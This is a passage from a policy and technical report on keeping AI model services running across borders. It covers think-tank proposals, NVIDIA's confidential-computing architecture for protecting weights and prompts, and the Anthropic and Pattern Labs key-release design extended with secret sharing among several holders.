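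CNAS recommends that the export programme support confidential computing, which at least two American cloud companies already offered in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. Because confidential computing costs more than ordinary hosting, CNAS suggests that federal financing cover part of the extra cost for sensitive work in health, finance and defence.

For example, Brazil's health ministry might use a closed American model in an American company's data centre near São Paulo, and an American court might order the company to hand over the ministry's prompts. If the ministry has encrypted them so that only an attested TEE can decrypt them, the company can hand over only unreadable data. This requires the ministry to check the attestation itself and the company to keep no readable copies in logs or on its front-end servers. Under those conditions, confidential computing removes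 much of the first fear, although ANSSI's warning about hostile administrators still applies.

It does not remove the second, because the host can still switch off the machines and the developer can still withhold the key. Two months before the order on Anthropic's models, CNAS acknowledged that fears of kill switches might be overblown.

Two of CNAS's other proposals do more for continuity. It advises governments to keep only their most sensitive work strictly within the country and to allow backups abroad for the rest. In 2021 a fire at the French company OVH's data centre in Strasbourg destroyed data for thousands of customers who had no backup elsewhere. When Iranian strikes took down two of Amazon's three data centres in the UAE, local rules on where data may be stored limited the use of backups in other countries. A backup abroad protects against fires and missiles, but not against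 a US government order if the same American cloud company runs it.

CNAS also wants the programme to offer open-weight models to countries willing to accept weaker performance in return for more control. A government that has downloaded such a model can keep running it without the developer's cooperation. This comes closer than CNAS's other proposals to removing the fear of a shutdown.

### Brookings on the risks of building abroad

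The United States has its own reasons to hesitate about foreign sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper in a planned series, examines which kinds of work could safely go to which countries. Its main concern is sites where companies develop frontier models. Companies more commonly use foreign sites to run finished models for users abroad, partly because a nearby data centre can respond faster. Google.org funds the project, and Google is one of the companies cleared to receive chips in the UAE.

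Brookings' first concern is that spies or insiders could steal weights or sabotage a site. It also notes that a host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how the site operates, and that even close allies' laws may conflict with American interests. If American companies came to rely on foreign sites, the host country could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings compares this, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips.

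These legal powers and this bargaining strength are among the main reasons a host country wants the data centre, so they can make national hosting both attractive to Abu Dhabi and worrying to Washington. A neutral host might ease the conflict by limiting what the country where it operates could demand, but it would first need that country's agreement.

Brookings' remaining concern is physical attack. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces also named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

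Reuters reported in September that the UAE was likely to spread later phases of the campus over several locations. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Brookings doubts that such protection would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

### Carnegie's case for building in allied countries

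Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment argue in *The Compute Coalition* that the United States should work with the Gulf states but avoid relying on them too heavily. They propose a loose coalition of democracies that would build data centres in places such as Canada, northern Europe and Australia. They cite the Gulf states' ties to China and interest in surveillance, and the risk of war. The Gulf's electricity supply is also limited. Its countries together produced just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States.

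A cost model compares a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over twelve years of operation. In the United States, such a centre would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. The model also estimates how much different setbacks would reduce that value.

| Change to the American data centre | Lost value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
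| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay matters most because a completed centre could initially earn nearly $200 million a month. Getting from project approval to running chips typically takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Differences in construction and labour costs matter less because computing equipment, which costs roughly the same everywhere, makes up about 80% of the initial investment.

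Excluding the effects of the war, the model put the UAE 3.5% ahead of the United States. With a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the UAE would fall 1.7% behind. A longer war, with a one-year delay and higher costs, would put it 7.8% behind and in sixth place.

The researchers trust the trends more than the exact figures, which rely on public data and many assumptions. The results still suggest that a host could choose a country for its law or physical safety without a large financial penalty, as long as it could get electricity quickly. As a rough illustration, at the American rate of loss, Germany's 18 extra months would remove about $800 million of value, or about 8%. A public host that did not aim for profit would mainly care that its users had to wait longer.

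Hosting models in an allied country would not have protected users from the June 2026 order, which made no exception for allies. The Carnegie proposal is meant to strengthen an American-led coalition, and it includes no promise from Washington to limit its power to cut off models. The researchers also acknowledge that a host country does not automatically control the models on its soil, and that a local copy falls behind without updates from its provider.

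### Who controls the building, the chips, the keys and the updates

In a hypothetical arrangement, the UAE government owns a data centre and its chips, while OpenAI supplies a closed model as an encrypted file and runs the key-release service. This example does not describe Stargate UAE.

| What is controlled | Who controls it | How soon losing it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The UAE | At once, if someone cut the power |
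| Chips | The UAE, with replacements subject to US rules | Within years, as chips wear out or become outdated |
| Key to the weights | OpenAI | At the next restart |
| Model updates | OpenAI | Within months, or sooner if someone finds a serious flaw |

If the United States ordered OpenAI to end the service, the UAE could keep the staff at work and the electricity on, but, as in the Geneva example, the model would run at most until the servers next restarted. After that, the UAE would have only an encrypted file, even if it seized every machine in the building.

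If the UAE held the key as well, it would be left, like the Geneva body, with an ageing model.

The UAE could still use the building and chips to run an open-weight model, whereas a country that had only bought subscriptions would first have to find machines. The UAE's choice of models might be limited, though, because it promised to cut its AI ties with China. It is unclear from the terms Reuters describes whether running a downloaded Chinese model would break that promise.

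### Which countries benefit from national hosting

National hosting suits a wealthy state that wants to keep its data at home and have a weaker model ready in an emergency. The state can tax the operator, inspect the site and enforce its own rules on data. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a country or bloc with even a few per cent of the world's AI computing power could gain influence by threatening to take it offline. But a host that carried out the threat would lose business and might never attract another foreign operator.

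Most countries can't afford a campus like Abu Dhabi's, and some will be offered service from another country's. The Abu Dhabi campus is meant to serve both the UAE and the wider region, and its planners point out that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres. A ministry in Addis Ababa that used a closed American model hosted on the campus would depend on the developer, the US government and the UAE. If it used the same model from a data centre in Virginia, it would depend only on the developer and the US government. A neutral host in Abu Dhabi could reduce the UAE's power over the ministry, but not the developer's or the US government's.

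## Hardware for running a model the host may not read: NVIDIA's reference architecture

In 2026 NVIDIA published a design for running a closed model in someone else's data centre, meant to prevent the administrators there from copying its weights. The developer ships the model encrypted, and the chips decrypt it only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, this design protects both the developer's weights and the users' data, whereas an online service protects only the weights and releasing the weights openly protects only the data.

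NVIDIA designed the architecture mainly for companies that want to run a closed model next to their own confidential data. A neutral host could use the same hardware, but it would own neither the model nor the data, so the hardware would have to keep both secret from the host.

### The confidential virtual machine and its GPUs

A cloud server usually runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts the memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it. Intel's version of this feature is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

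In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the developer prepares everything that runs inside the CVM, including the operating system and the program that serves the model. The developer also supplies the weights as an encrypted file. The host starts and runs the CVM but has no key to the weights.

Most of the model's arithmetic takes place on NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own confidential mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent security analysis, explains that this mode works only together with a CVM on an Intel or AMD main processor. An attacker who broke the main processor's protection could therefore steal the weights even if the GPU had no flaw.

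Data also has to travel between the processor and the GPU, across wiring that the host could tap. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to protect it. With a bounce buffer, the CVM encrypts the data and puts it in memory that anyone on the machine can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it in its own protected memory. On newer hardware, the GPU can instead join the trusted execution environment and exchange data with the CVM directly, over a connection that the hardware encrypts. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this second method.

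According to Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models with confidential computing, the hardware encrypts the CPU's memory and the connections between chips, but not the GPU's cores or the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them. The weights and prompts are therefore unencrypted inside the GPU package, where the design relies on access controls and on the difficulty of opening the package without destroying it.

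NVIDIA's reference architecture requires that the protected boundary contain every program that can access readable weights, prompts, answers, intermediate results or the model's cache of the conversation so far. A gateway that decrypts prompts to check them for misuse must therefore run inside the boundary. The host's operating system, the hypervisor, the storage and the network stack stay outside.

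### One attestation from two kinds of chip

The developer releases the key only after checking both the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure:

1. The host starts the developer's CVM on a server with its GPUs in confidential mode.
2. A verifier, a program outside the CVM, sends it a fresh random number called a nonce.
3. Software in the CVM collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with measurements of the CVM's own software, and ties all of it to the nonce.
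4. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements of approved hardware settings and software.
5. If everything matches, the key-release service confirms who is asking and sends the key to the CVM through an encrypted channel.
6. The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a chip), revoked certificates and hardware with a security feature switched off.

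The verifier needs both kinds of evidence. If it checked only the GPU, the host could attach a genuine GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and read the weights from the server's main memory. If it checked only the processor, a genuine CVM could send the weights to a GPU that exposes them to the host.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says the check normally happens once, when the service starts, so it does not slow down individual requests. But a machine that has passed the check keeps the key even if somebody later discovers a flaw in its firmware. The host's rules would have to set a deadline for restarting such machines, because the developer can't force a new check from outside.

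### Who runs the verifier, and who vouches for the chips

NVIDIA built its example with Fortanix, a security company that supplies both the verifier and the key-release service. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, these can run in Fortanix's cloud or on the customer's premises, and other suppliers' products could replace them. In a related design from NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the verifier passes specialised evidence to the manufacturers. NVIDIA's online service checks the GPU, and Intel's can check the processor. The security company CENSUS also used both manufacturers' services when it tested combined attestation on Google Cloud with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

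A neutral host could run its own verifier, but it would still depend on the chip manufacturers. NVIDIA fuses a secret signing key into each GPU at the factory. A verifier accepts the GPU's signature because NVIDIA has certified that key, and it checks the GPU's firmware against reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Intel or AMD has the same role for the processor.

All three manufacturers are American. If the United States ordered NVIDIA to stop supporting the Geneva host from the earlier example, the GPUs would keep working, but the host's verifier might no longer be able to obtain current reference values or check whether NVIDIA had revoked a certificate. A strict verifier would then withhold the key at the next restart. NVIDIA recommends that sites without an internet connection store the GPU reference values in advance. These values would let the host restart its existing configuration,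 but not approve new firmware that fixed a security flaw.

Rival states sharing a host would find it harder to trust the chip manufacturer. Allen and colleagues warned that a manufacturer could help a spy agency produce valid attestations for a fake TEE. The host's verifier would accept them because the signatures would be genuine. Inspecting the servers and buying them through several dealers would make targeted tampering harder, but a Chinese ministry would still have to rely on an American company's assurances about its chips.

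The host could not easily use another kind of accelerator. elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* having learned at an industry workshop in October 2025 that Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, did not yet support confidential computing. A developer that serves its model on TPUs might have to adapt it to NVIDIA's GPUs before a neutral host could run it with confidential computing.

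### What each party controls

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties. It treats the organisation that owns the data and the person who types the prompt as separate parties, though elsewhere both count as the user.

| Party | What it controls | What others trust it to do | What it is never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the contents of the CVM and the conditions for releasing the key | Define the approved software and protect the weights | The user's systems, stored data and operating logs |
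| Organisation that owns the data | Who may use the model, and how long to keep data | Decide what may enter the service and what others may log | Readable weights and their key |
| Host | Machines, firmware updates, network and storage | Launch the CVM correctly and keep it available | Readable weights, their key and the CVM's decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Start-up and attestation software | Make the protection work and fix flaws | The key, unless it also runs the key-release service |
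| Application developer | The gateway and the way the application handles prompts | Follow the data owner's rules on access and logging | Readable weights and their key |
| Key-release authority | Reference values and the release policy | Apply the policy and keep a record | Administrative access to the host or CVM, by default |
| Person using the model | Prompts and files | Send only permitted data | The model's internals |

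In the Geneva example, the international body would be the host and the thirty ministries would own the data. The table does not specify who should act as the key-release authority. That choice matters most for continuity, and the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design addresses it.

Updates require several of these parties to cooperate. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns responsibility for firmware to the server's manufacturer and the host. If the host installs new firmware before the key-release authority has approved its measurements, the next restart will fail.

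The developer's role should worry the ministries most. NVIDIA says in its introduction that the developer does not see inputs or outputs, but the developer writes the software that handles them in readable form. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design does not protect against a malicious CVM image from the developer. It expects most parties to accept signed software, approved measurements and limits on network traffic without reading each other's source code. For sensitive deployments, it suggests a source-code review, an outside audit or a reproducible build, which lets others confirm that the published code produces the running program.

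A neutral host could pay for one thorough review on behalf of thirty ministries, many of which could not afford their own. It could also block the CVM from contacting any address that is not on an agreed list. The CVM would still need encrypted connections to the verifier and the key-release service. If the developer operated the key-release service, the host could not tell from the traffic alone whether the CVM was sending prompts there, so the review would need to examine the code that connects to it with special care.

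### Spreading a large model across protected chips

Suppose that a developer wants the Geneva body to run a model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. This example is an illustration and does not describe a particular model. The weights fill 2 trillion bytes, or 2 TB. A GPU with 192 GB of memory can hold only a small part of them:

2,000 GB ÷ 192 GB = 10.4, so the weights need at least 11 GPUs.

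The real number would be higher, because the GPUs also need memory for every conversation in progress. A common server with eight such GPUs has 1,536 GB, which is too little. If the developer compressed each parameter to half a byte, the weights would fit on six GPUs, though the model's answers might be worse.

The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results while computing an answer, so the protected boundary must include all of them and the connections between them. NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs is called NVLink, and its protection has improved with each generation of chips.

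Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, can combine eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in one CVM. The attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. The host's software cannot use the GPUs while they belong to the CVM, but someone who tapped the wiring could read the data. Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware built into NVLink. A customer confirmed running servers with eight B200 GPUs and full NVLink encryption in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

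The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes it as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to provide confidential computing at this scale.

The table applies the example to these systems, using 288 GB of memory per GPU. Supermicro's *Secure AI* gives this figure for Blackwell's B300 model, and StorageReview gives it for Rubin.

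| System | Largest protected group | NVLink | Room for 2 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper server | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted | No |
| Blackwell B300 server | 8 GPUs, 2,304 GB | Encrypted | Yes, with 304 GB left for conversations |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs, 20,736 GB | Encrypted | Yes, with about 18,700 GB left |

Memory would be tight on the B300 server, since dividing 304 GB among hundreds of officials with long documents would leave little for each. The host could not simply add GPUs from another server, because NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA among the features its confidential modes do not support. That feature lets a network card write directly to a GPU's memory without going through the processor, and large models normally rely on it when they run on several servers.

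Confidential mode also makes it harder to share hardware between models. In the container version of the design, NVIDIA requires all the GPUs in a multi-GPU server to belong to one CVM. NVIDIA does not support splitting a single GPU among several users in confidential mode. A neutral host that offered large closed models from three developers would therefore need at least three servers, plus spares, even if few people used each model.

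### How much speed the protection costs

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential mode on. Its benchmark ran Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters stored at one byte each, on a B300 server with Intel processors. NVIDIA measured how many tokens each GPU produced per second in the same tests with confidential mode on and off. The table shows some of the results.

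| Simultaneous requests | Slowdown with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Slowdown with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen combinations NVIDIA tested reached 98% of normal speed, but the worst still reached 92.5%. NVIDIA also recorded how long users waited for the first token of an answer, but its results table omits this measure.

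The GPU's arithmetic causes almost none of the slowdown. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. Phala found the bottleneck in the connection between the CVM and the GPU, where transfers wait for one another and each takes a long time to set up. Phala sells confidential computing, but its explanation agrees with NVIDIA's finding that small pieces of work slow down most, because the processor has to encrypt each one before sending it to the GPU. Changes to SGLang, the open-source program that served the model, reduced the problem by sending work in larger batches and by copying results back while the GPU continued computing. A host using older software could expect a larger slowdown. Every restart would also take longer, because 2 TB of weights would have to load through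 the same connection.

NVIDIA's choice of baseline may have made the slowdown from protection look smaller. NVIDIA ran the unprotected server without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. A commercial service that turned the option on might be faster than this baseline.

gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* gives a much larger loss, 61%, for the same model and serving program. It attributes the loss to a missing feature called multicast, which lets one GPU send the same data to several others at once. The figure comes from a software ticket filed by Verda, a European cloud company. The article does not give the test settings, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it is consistent with the concern about the baseline, since both involve fast exchanges between GPUs.

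A service that needs 100 GPUs without protection would need about 109 with it at NVIDIA's worst figure, or about 257 if Verda's figure means that output falls by 61%. The example model is also five times as large as the one NVIDIA tested, and a larger model spread over more GPUs may depend more on communication between them. A neutral host should therefore test its own model on the exact hardware before it signs a contract, and compare the result with the fastest unprotected configuration.

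### What companies have deployed and NVIDIA has validated

Some developers already place closed models on other organisations' machines in this way. NVIDIA reports that SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, and the server maker Dell use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect the weights and customers' data on Dell's systems. Deepgram, which develops speech models, works with Fortanix to do the same on the premises of regulated companies. NVIDIA's descriptions do not give the number of customers, the size of the models or the results of any outside security test. They support the claim that developers will accept the arrangement commercially, but provide little evidence about whether it would withstand a hostile state.

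NVIDIA added another option, Confidential Bare Metal, in October 2026. A developer takes over a whole physical server in somebody else's data centre and manages all the software, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The Canadian developer Cohere plans to use it in its Model Vault service. The option might reassure developers who distrust a host's hypervisor, but a neutral host would then only rent out servers. The developer would operate the service and could stop it, much as in vendor-run hosting on rented machines.

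Cohere's involvement is still useful to a neutral host because Cohere is Canadian, and so less exposed to US government orders than Anthropic or OpenAI. But its models would run on American chips with American certificates.

The configuration that NVIDIA validated with Fortanix is smaller than a frontier service would need. Each test server was a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs of 96 GB each. The 2 TB model would need 21 of these GPUs, spread over three servers. According to NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions*, the design does not yet handle deployments that grow across many servers. The host would have to write its own software to place, start and update the CVMs.

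The container version handles growth better. It uses Kubernetes, a common program for distributing work among servers, and the developer doesn't have to build a complete operating system for every release. For this version, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the RTX PRO 6000 only for CVMs with a single GPU, but allows several B200 GPUs in one CVM. NVIDIA does not list the B300 as supported for either version, though it used the B300 for the benchmark and Bertani describes renting out confidential B300 servers at Verda. NVIDIA's *Conclusion* advises operators to check every component against the validated configuration. A neutral host that bought B300 servers for the example model would have to do much of that validation itself.

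### Attacks and failures the design does not stop

NVIDIA does not claim to protect against flaws in the software inside the CVM. If the program serving the model has a bug, an attacker could send a prompt that exploits it, take control of the program, and read the weights and other users' prompts. The attestation would still look correct, because the approved program is running. It would also look correct if the approved program wrote prompts to an ordinary log. A dishonest administrator of the verifier or the key-release service could also approve the wrong software.

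Side channels are another admitted gap. A side channel reveals a secret indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes or the pattern of a program's memory use. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security talk at the MLSys conference in 2026, described a related weakness in NVIDIA's GPUs. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves some details of the command queue readable, and the researchers could locate that queue by searching memory for an address that points to itself. This does not mean that they extracted weights or prompts. The talk concluded that NVIDIA protects bulk data well but does not always protect the information around it, and that NVIDIA's secret components still make outside analysis difficult. Rival governments therefore could not fully examine the hardware that is supposed to protect them from each other.

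NVIDIA treats most physical attacks as out of scope and tells operators to keep the servers in secure data centres. Bertani promises stronger protection, saying that someone who removed a server from the rack and probed its memory or wiring would recover only encrypted data. A neutral host should base its plans on NVIDIA's more cautious position, because the host's own staff will have physical access to the machines. RAND's design for a secure data centre addresses that risk.

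As with other forms of confidential computing, the host can still switch the service off. NVIDIA's remedy is to run copies on other machines. To guard against a shutdown by the operator or the local government, a neutral host would need those copies to be in other countries and under separate operators. Each copy would need its own attested hardware and a way to obtain the key.

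## Who holds the key to the weights: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

NVIDIA's architecture does not specify who should run the key-release service. Whoever runs it can stop a neutral host at its next restart by withholding the key, and anyone who compromises it can steal the model. The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 covers key release in detail. Because their concern was theft, it does not address government orders or shared control of a key. Anthropic called its own work on the subject an early sketch and did not commit to building any particular part.

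### From an encrypted file to a running model

The developer encrypts the weights with a random weight key, then encrypts that key with a wrapping key that never leaves the key-release service. Cryptographers call this envelope encryption. The encrypted weights and encrypted weight key can sit together in ordinary cloud storage, because neither is useful without the wrapping key.

The extra layer saves a lot of work. A typical weight key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and the key-release service handles only those bytes. To change the wrapping key, a developer re-encrypts the 32 bytes instead of the weights, which fill 2 TB in the earlier example.

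When a server starts, the service checks its attestation, much as in NVIDIA's procedure. A temporary pair of keys protects the weight key on its way to the TEE:

1. The program in the TEE creates the pair. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
2. The hardware includes the temporary public key in the attestation that it signs.
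3. The program sends the attestation and the encrypted weight key to the service over an encrypted connection.
4. If the attestation meets the release policy, the service decrypts the weight key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key.
5. The program decrypts the weight key with its private key, then decrypts the weights.

The attestation has to include the temporary public key because the host carries every message between the TEE and the service. Otherwise a dishonest host could substitute its own public key and receive a weight key that it could decrypt. The hardware's signature covers the public key, so substituting another one makes the attestation invalid.

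In this design, access to the weights depends on meeting the release policy, not on knowing a password. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the policy can therefore in effect decrypt the model, even if the policy was correct before the edit.

An outdated policy is also dangerous. If the developer replaces a flawed program but forgets to remove the old program's measurement from the approved list, an attacker can start the old program on genuine hardware, receive the key in the normal way and use the flaw to read the weights. A neutral host whose members took weeks to agree on each change would leave flawed programs approved for longer than a single company would. The host could let any one member suspend an old version immediately and require wider agreement only to approve a new one, but each member could then disrupt the service.

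### Where the key-release service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the one the host's cloud already offers, in an account belonging to the developer. Such services often have built-in support for checking attestations. In their example, an attacker takes over the administrator account of a developer that uses Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, and grants itself permission to decrypt with one change to the policy. The cloud company could do the same, since it has physical and network access to the service.

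A developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, perhaps in another company's cloud. The developer then has to write a secure key service, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over the public internet. A mistake in the attestation check would be especially serious, because the service would give the key to a fake TEE.

The service can also run inside the TEE, next to the model. The wrapping key is created there and never leaves. RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights, and the top two effectively require this placement. According to Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report, so the report is not independent support for the design.

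A service inside the TEE still needs careful engineering, and some kinds of TEE have no permanent storage for a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a workaround that keeps the TEE on all the time and the wrapping key in its encrypted memory. A power cut could then destroy the only copy of the key, leaving the host with a file that nobody could decrypt.

| Where the service runs | Main weakness | After an order like that of June 2026 |
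|---|---|---|
| The host's cloud | Someone with control of the account or the cloud edits the policy | The developer or the cloud company could refuse the next release |
| The developer's own machine | Errors in the service or in its attestation check | The developer could refuse the next release |
| Inside the TEE | Engineering errors, and loss of the key if the machine stops | The model could keep running until the machine stopped or the key was lost |

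A neutral host would probably want someone other than the developer to control the service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against that. If another party controls the service and only software settings restrict what it can do, that party can technically decrypt the weights. The warning applies to the arrangement NVIDIA described in 2026, where the developer sets the release policy but uploads it, with the keys, to a service on the premises where the model runs. If the Geneva body from the earlier examples used that arrangement, the service would need its own hardware protection, or the body's administrators could take the key from it.

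Anthropic mentions exploring a version of the design in which other parties check the trusted code themselves and run independent key servers. The reason it gives is stronger protection for each piece of data. It does not discuss whether those servers could keep a model running without Anthropic's consent.

### Keeping the service offline by default

A model needs its decryption key only when it starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest that developers of particularly risky models consider keeping the key-release service offline except when a machine has to decrypt the weights. Developers could connect it by hand or automatically. The two organizations also recommend logging every use. An attacker with a stolen password can't use it to get the key while the service is offline, and an unexpected entry is easy to notice in a short log.

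If the Geneva body restarted its servers in a planned batch once a week and connected the service for one hour, attackers could reach the service for only one of the week's 168 hours. But a server that crashed between restarts would stay down until somebody connected the service again. The body could avoid the wait by keeping spare servers switched on with the model already loaded. That would cost money, and each spare would be another machine still holding readable weights if the developer decided to withdraw them.

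### Checking the program inside the TEE

As with NVIDIA's design, a valid attestation does not show that the approved program is safe. A few extra lines of code in that program could send the weights or the prompts to an outsider.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code. Inspection would not expose the model, because the generic loader contains no secrets. If the developer and the host share the code only with each other, the developer can confirm that the weights do not leak and the host can confirm that the prompts do not leak, but users would have to trust what they report. Publishing the code lets users check too, which would suit thirty ministries that do not fully trust the developer, the host or one another.

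Anthropic wants to keep the loader small and run most of its inference software outside the trusted part, where engineers could change it often without endangering the secrets. A neutral host would benefit because its members would have to approve a new version only when the loader changed. However, the loader in Anthropic's sketch also accepts accelerator programs signed by the company's own build server. The ministries would need to know what that server signs, because those programs process their data.

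Source code is text that people can read, and a compiler turns it into the binary, the file that the machine runs. Someone can inspect the source code, find nothing wrong, and still run a binary that does something else. If the developer builds the binary, the ministries can't be sure the developer didn't add a way to copy their prompts. If the host builds it, the developer can't be sure the host didn't add a way to copy the weights.

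A reproducible build solves this because the same source code and tools produce an identical binary every time. One party compiles the program and publishes the binary. The others compile it on their own machines and compare the hashes. If the hashes match, they discard their own copies and approve the published one. Its measurement then goes on the list of approved values.

Making a build reproducible takes care, because many compilers write the date or a folder name into the binary, and one changed byte gives a different hash. The build usually has three stages, all of which must be reproducible: compiling the program, putting it into a container with the other software it needs, and packaging the container for the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Bazel, a build tool that can do this for Google's confidential computing service. If a reproducible build is impossible, specialists can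 use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source code, or the parties can rely on a binary that an outside group has already checked.

Matching hashes do not rule out a corrupted tool, because ministries that all download the same tampered compiler will all produce the same tampered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference that described a build process that fetched its tools over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced those tools. The two organizations advise vetting the tools and starting from an empty container, so that the program includes as little third-party software as possible.

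### Splitting the key among five holders

A neutral host could extend the design so that no single party controls the wrapping key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable method, secret sharing, in 1979. The secret is one point on a parabola, and each holder receives a different point. Any three holders can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and recover the key, but two can't, because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points.

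The following example is an illustration with very small numbers. The secret is 11, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and writes:

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. At x = 0 the formula gives 11, the secret. At x = 3 it gives 11 + 9 + 45 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 14. The values at x = 1 to 5 are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15, and they go in that order to the developer, the host body, State A, State B and an auditor.

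If the developer, the host body and State A combine their shares, they can calculate the value at x = 0 from those at 1, 2 and 3:

3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 14 = 11

The host body and the two states can do it without the developer. The multipliers differ because their points lie at 2, 3 and 4:

6 × 3 − 8 × 14 + 3 × 1 = −91, and adding 6 × 17 = 102 gives 11.

Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret. The developer and the host body can work out from the first calculation that the secret is the third share minus 3, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. A real scheme works the same way but uses a prime large enough for a 256-bit key.

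The table shows what each coalition could do if it also had the encrypted weights, the encrypted weight key and suitable hardware.

| Coalition | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Any one or two holders | Neither recover the key nor stop the other holders from recovering it |
| Developer, host body and any one other | Restart the service in the normal way |
| Developer and both states | Move the model to a new host |
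| Developer, auditor and either state | Move the model to a new host with the support of only one state |
| Host body and both states | Restart the service against the developer's wishes |
| Host body, auditor and either state | Restart the service against the wishes of the developer and the other state |
| Both states and the auditor | Move the model to a new host without the developer or the present host |
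| Any four or all five | Anything that the groups of three within them can do |

Any three holders can also block a restart by refusing, because that leaves only two shares. The quorum, the minimum number of holders who must act together, therefore determines both how easily the key can be stolen and how easily the service can be stopped. If the Geneva body raised the quorum to four, theft would require one more accomplice, but two refusals could stop the service.

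The holders should be grouped by the government that can direct them, not only listed by name. If the developer and the auditor are American companies and State A is the United States, the US government could direct three of the five shares, enough both to assemble the key and to prevent every restart. Replacing the auditor with a Swiss firm would leave the US government with two shares, too few to do either.

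The quorum also has to control changes to the release policy, because splitting the key would protect very little if the body's chief engineer could edit the policy alone. The holders should send their shares only to an attested TEE that deletes the key after use. If three holders send them to an ordinary computer, its administrator has the key from then on and no longer needs a quorum. In a related approach, threshold cryptography, each holder performs part of the decryption with its own share, and nobody ever assembles the key. NIST, the US standards agency, scheduled a third series of online talks on multi-party threshold methods for September and October 2026.

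### A veto for the developer or continuity for the users

Under the five-way split, an order to the developer alone would not stop the service. Four of the ten possible groups of three leave the developer out, and any of them could restart the model. That would protect the ministries from a repeat of June 2026, at least technically.

The same four groups are a serious problem for the developer because they could release the key to a program it never approved and copy the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the developer does not want to have to trust the host or the users, but this arrangement would require it to trust several of them together. The American government might also regard giving a foreign quorum enough shares to decrypt the weights as an export of the model, so the developer would want a licence before handing over the shares.

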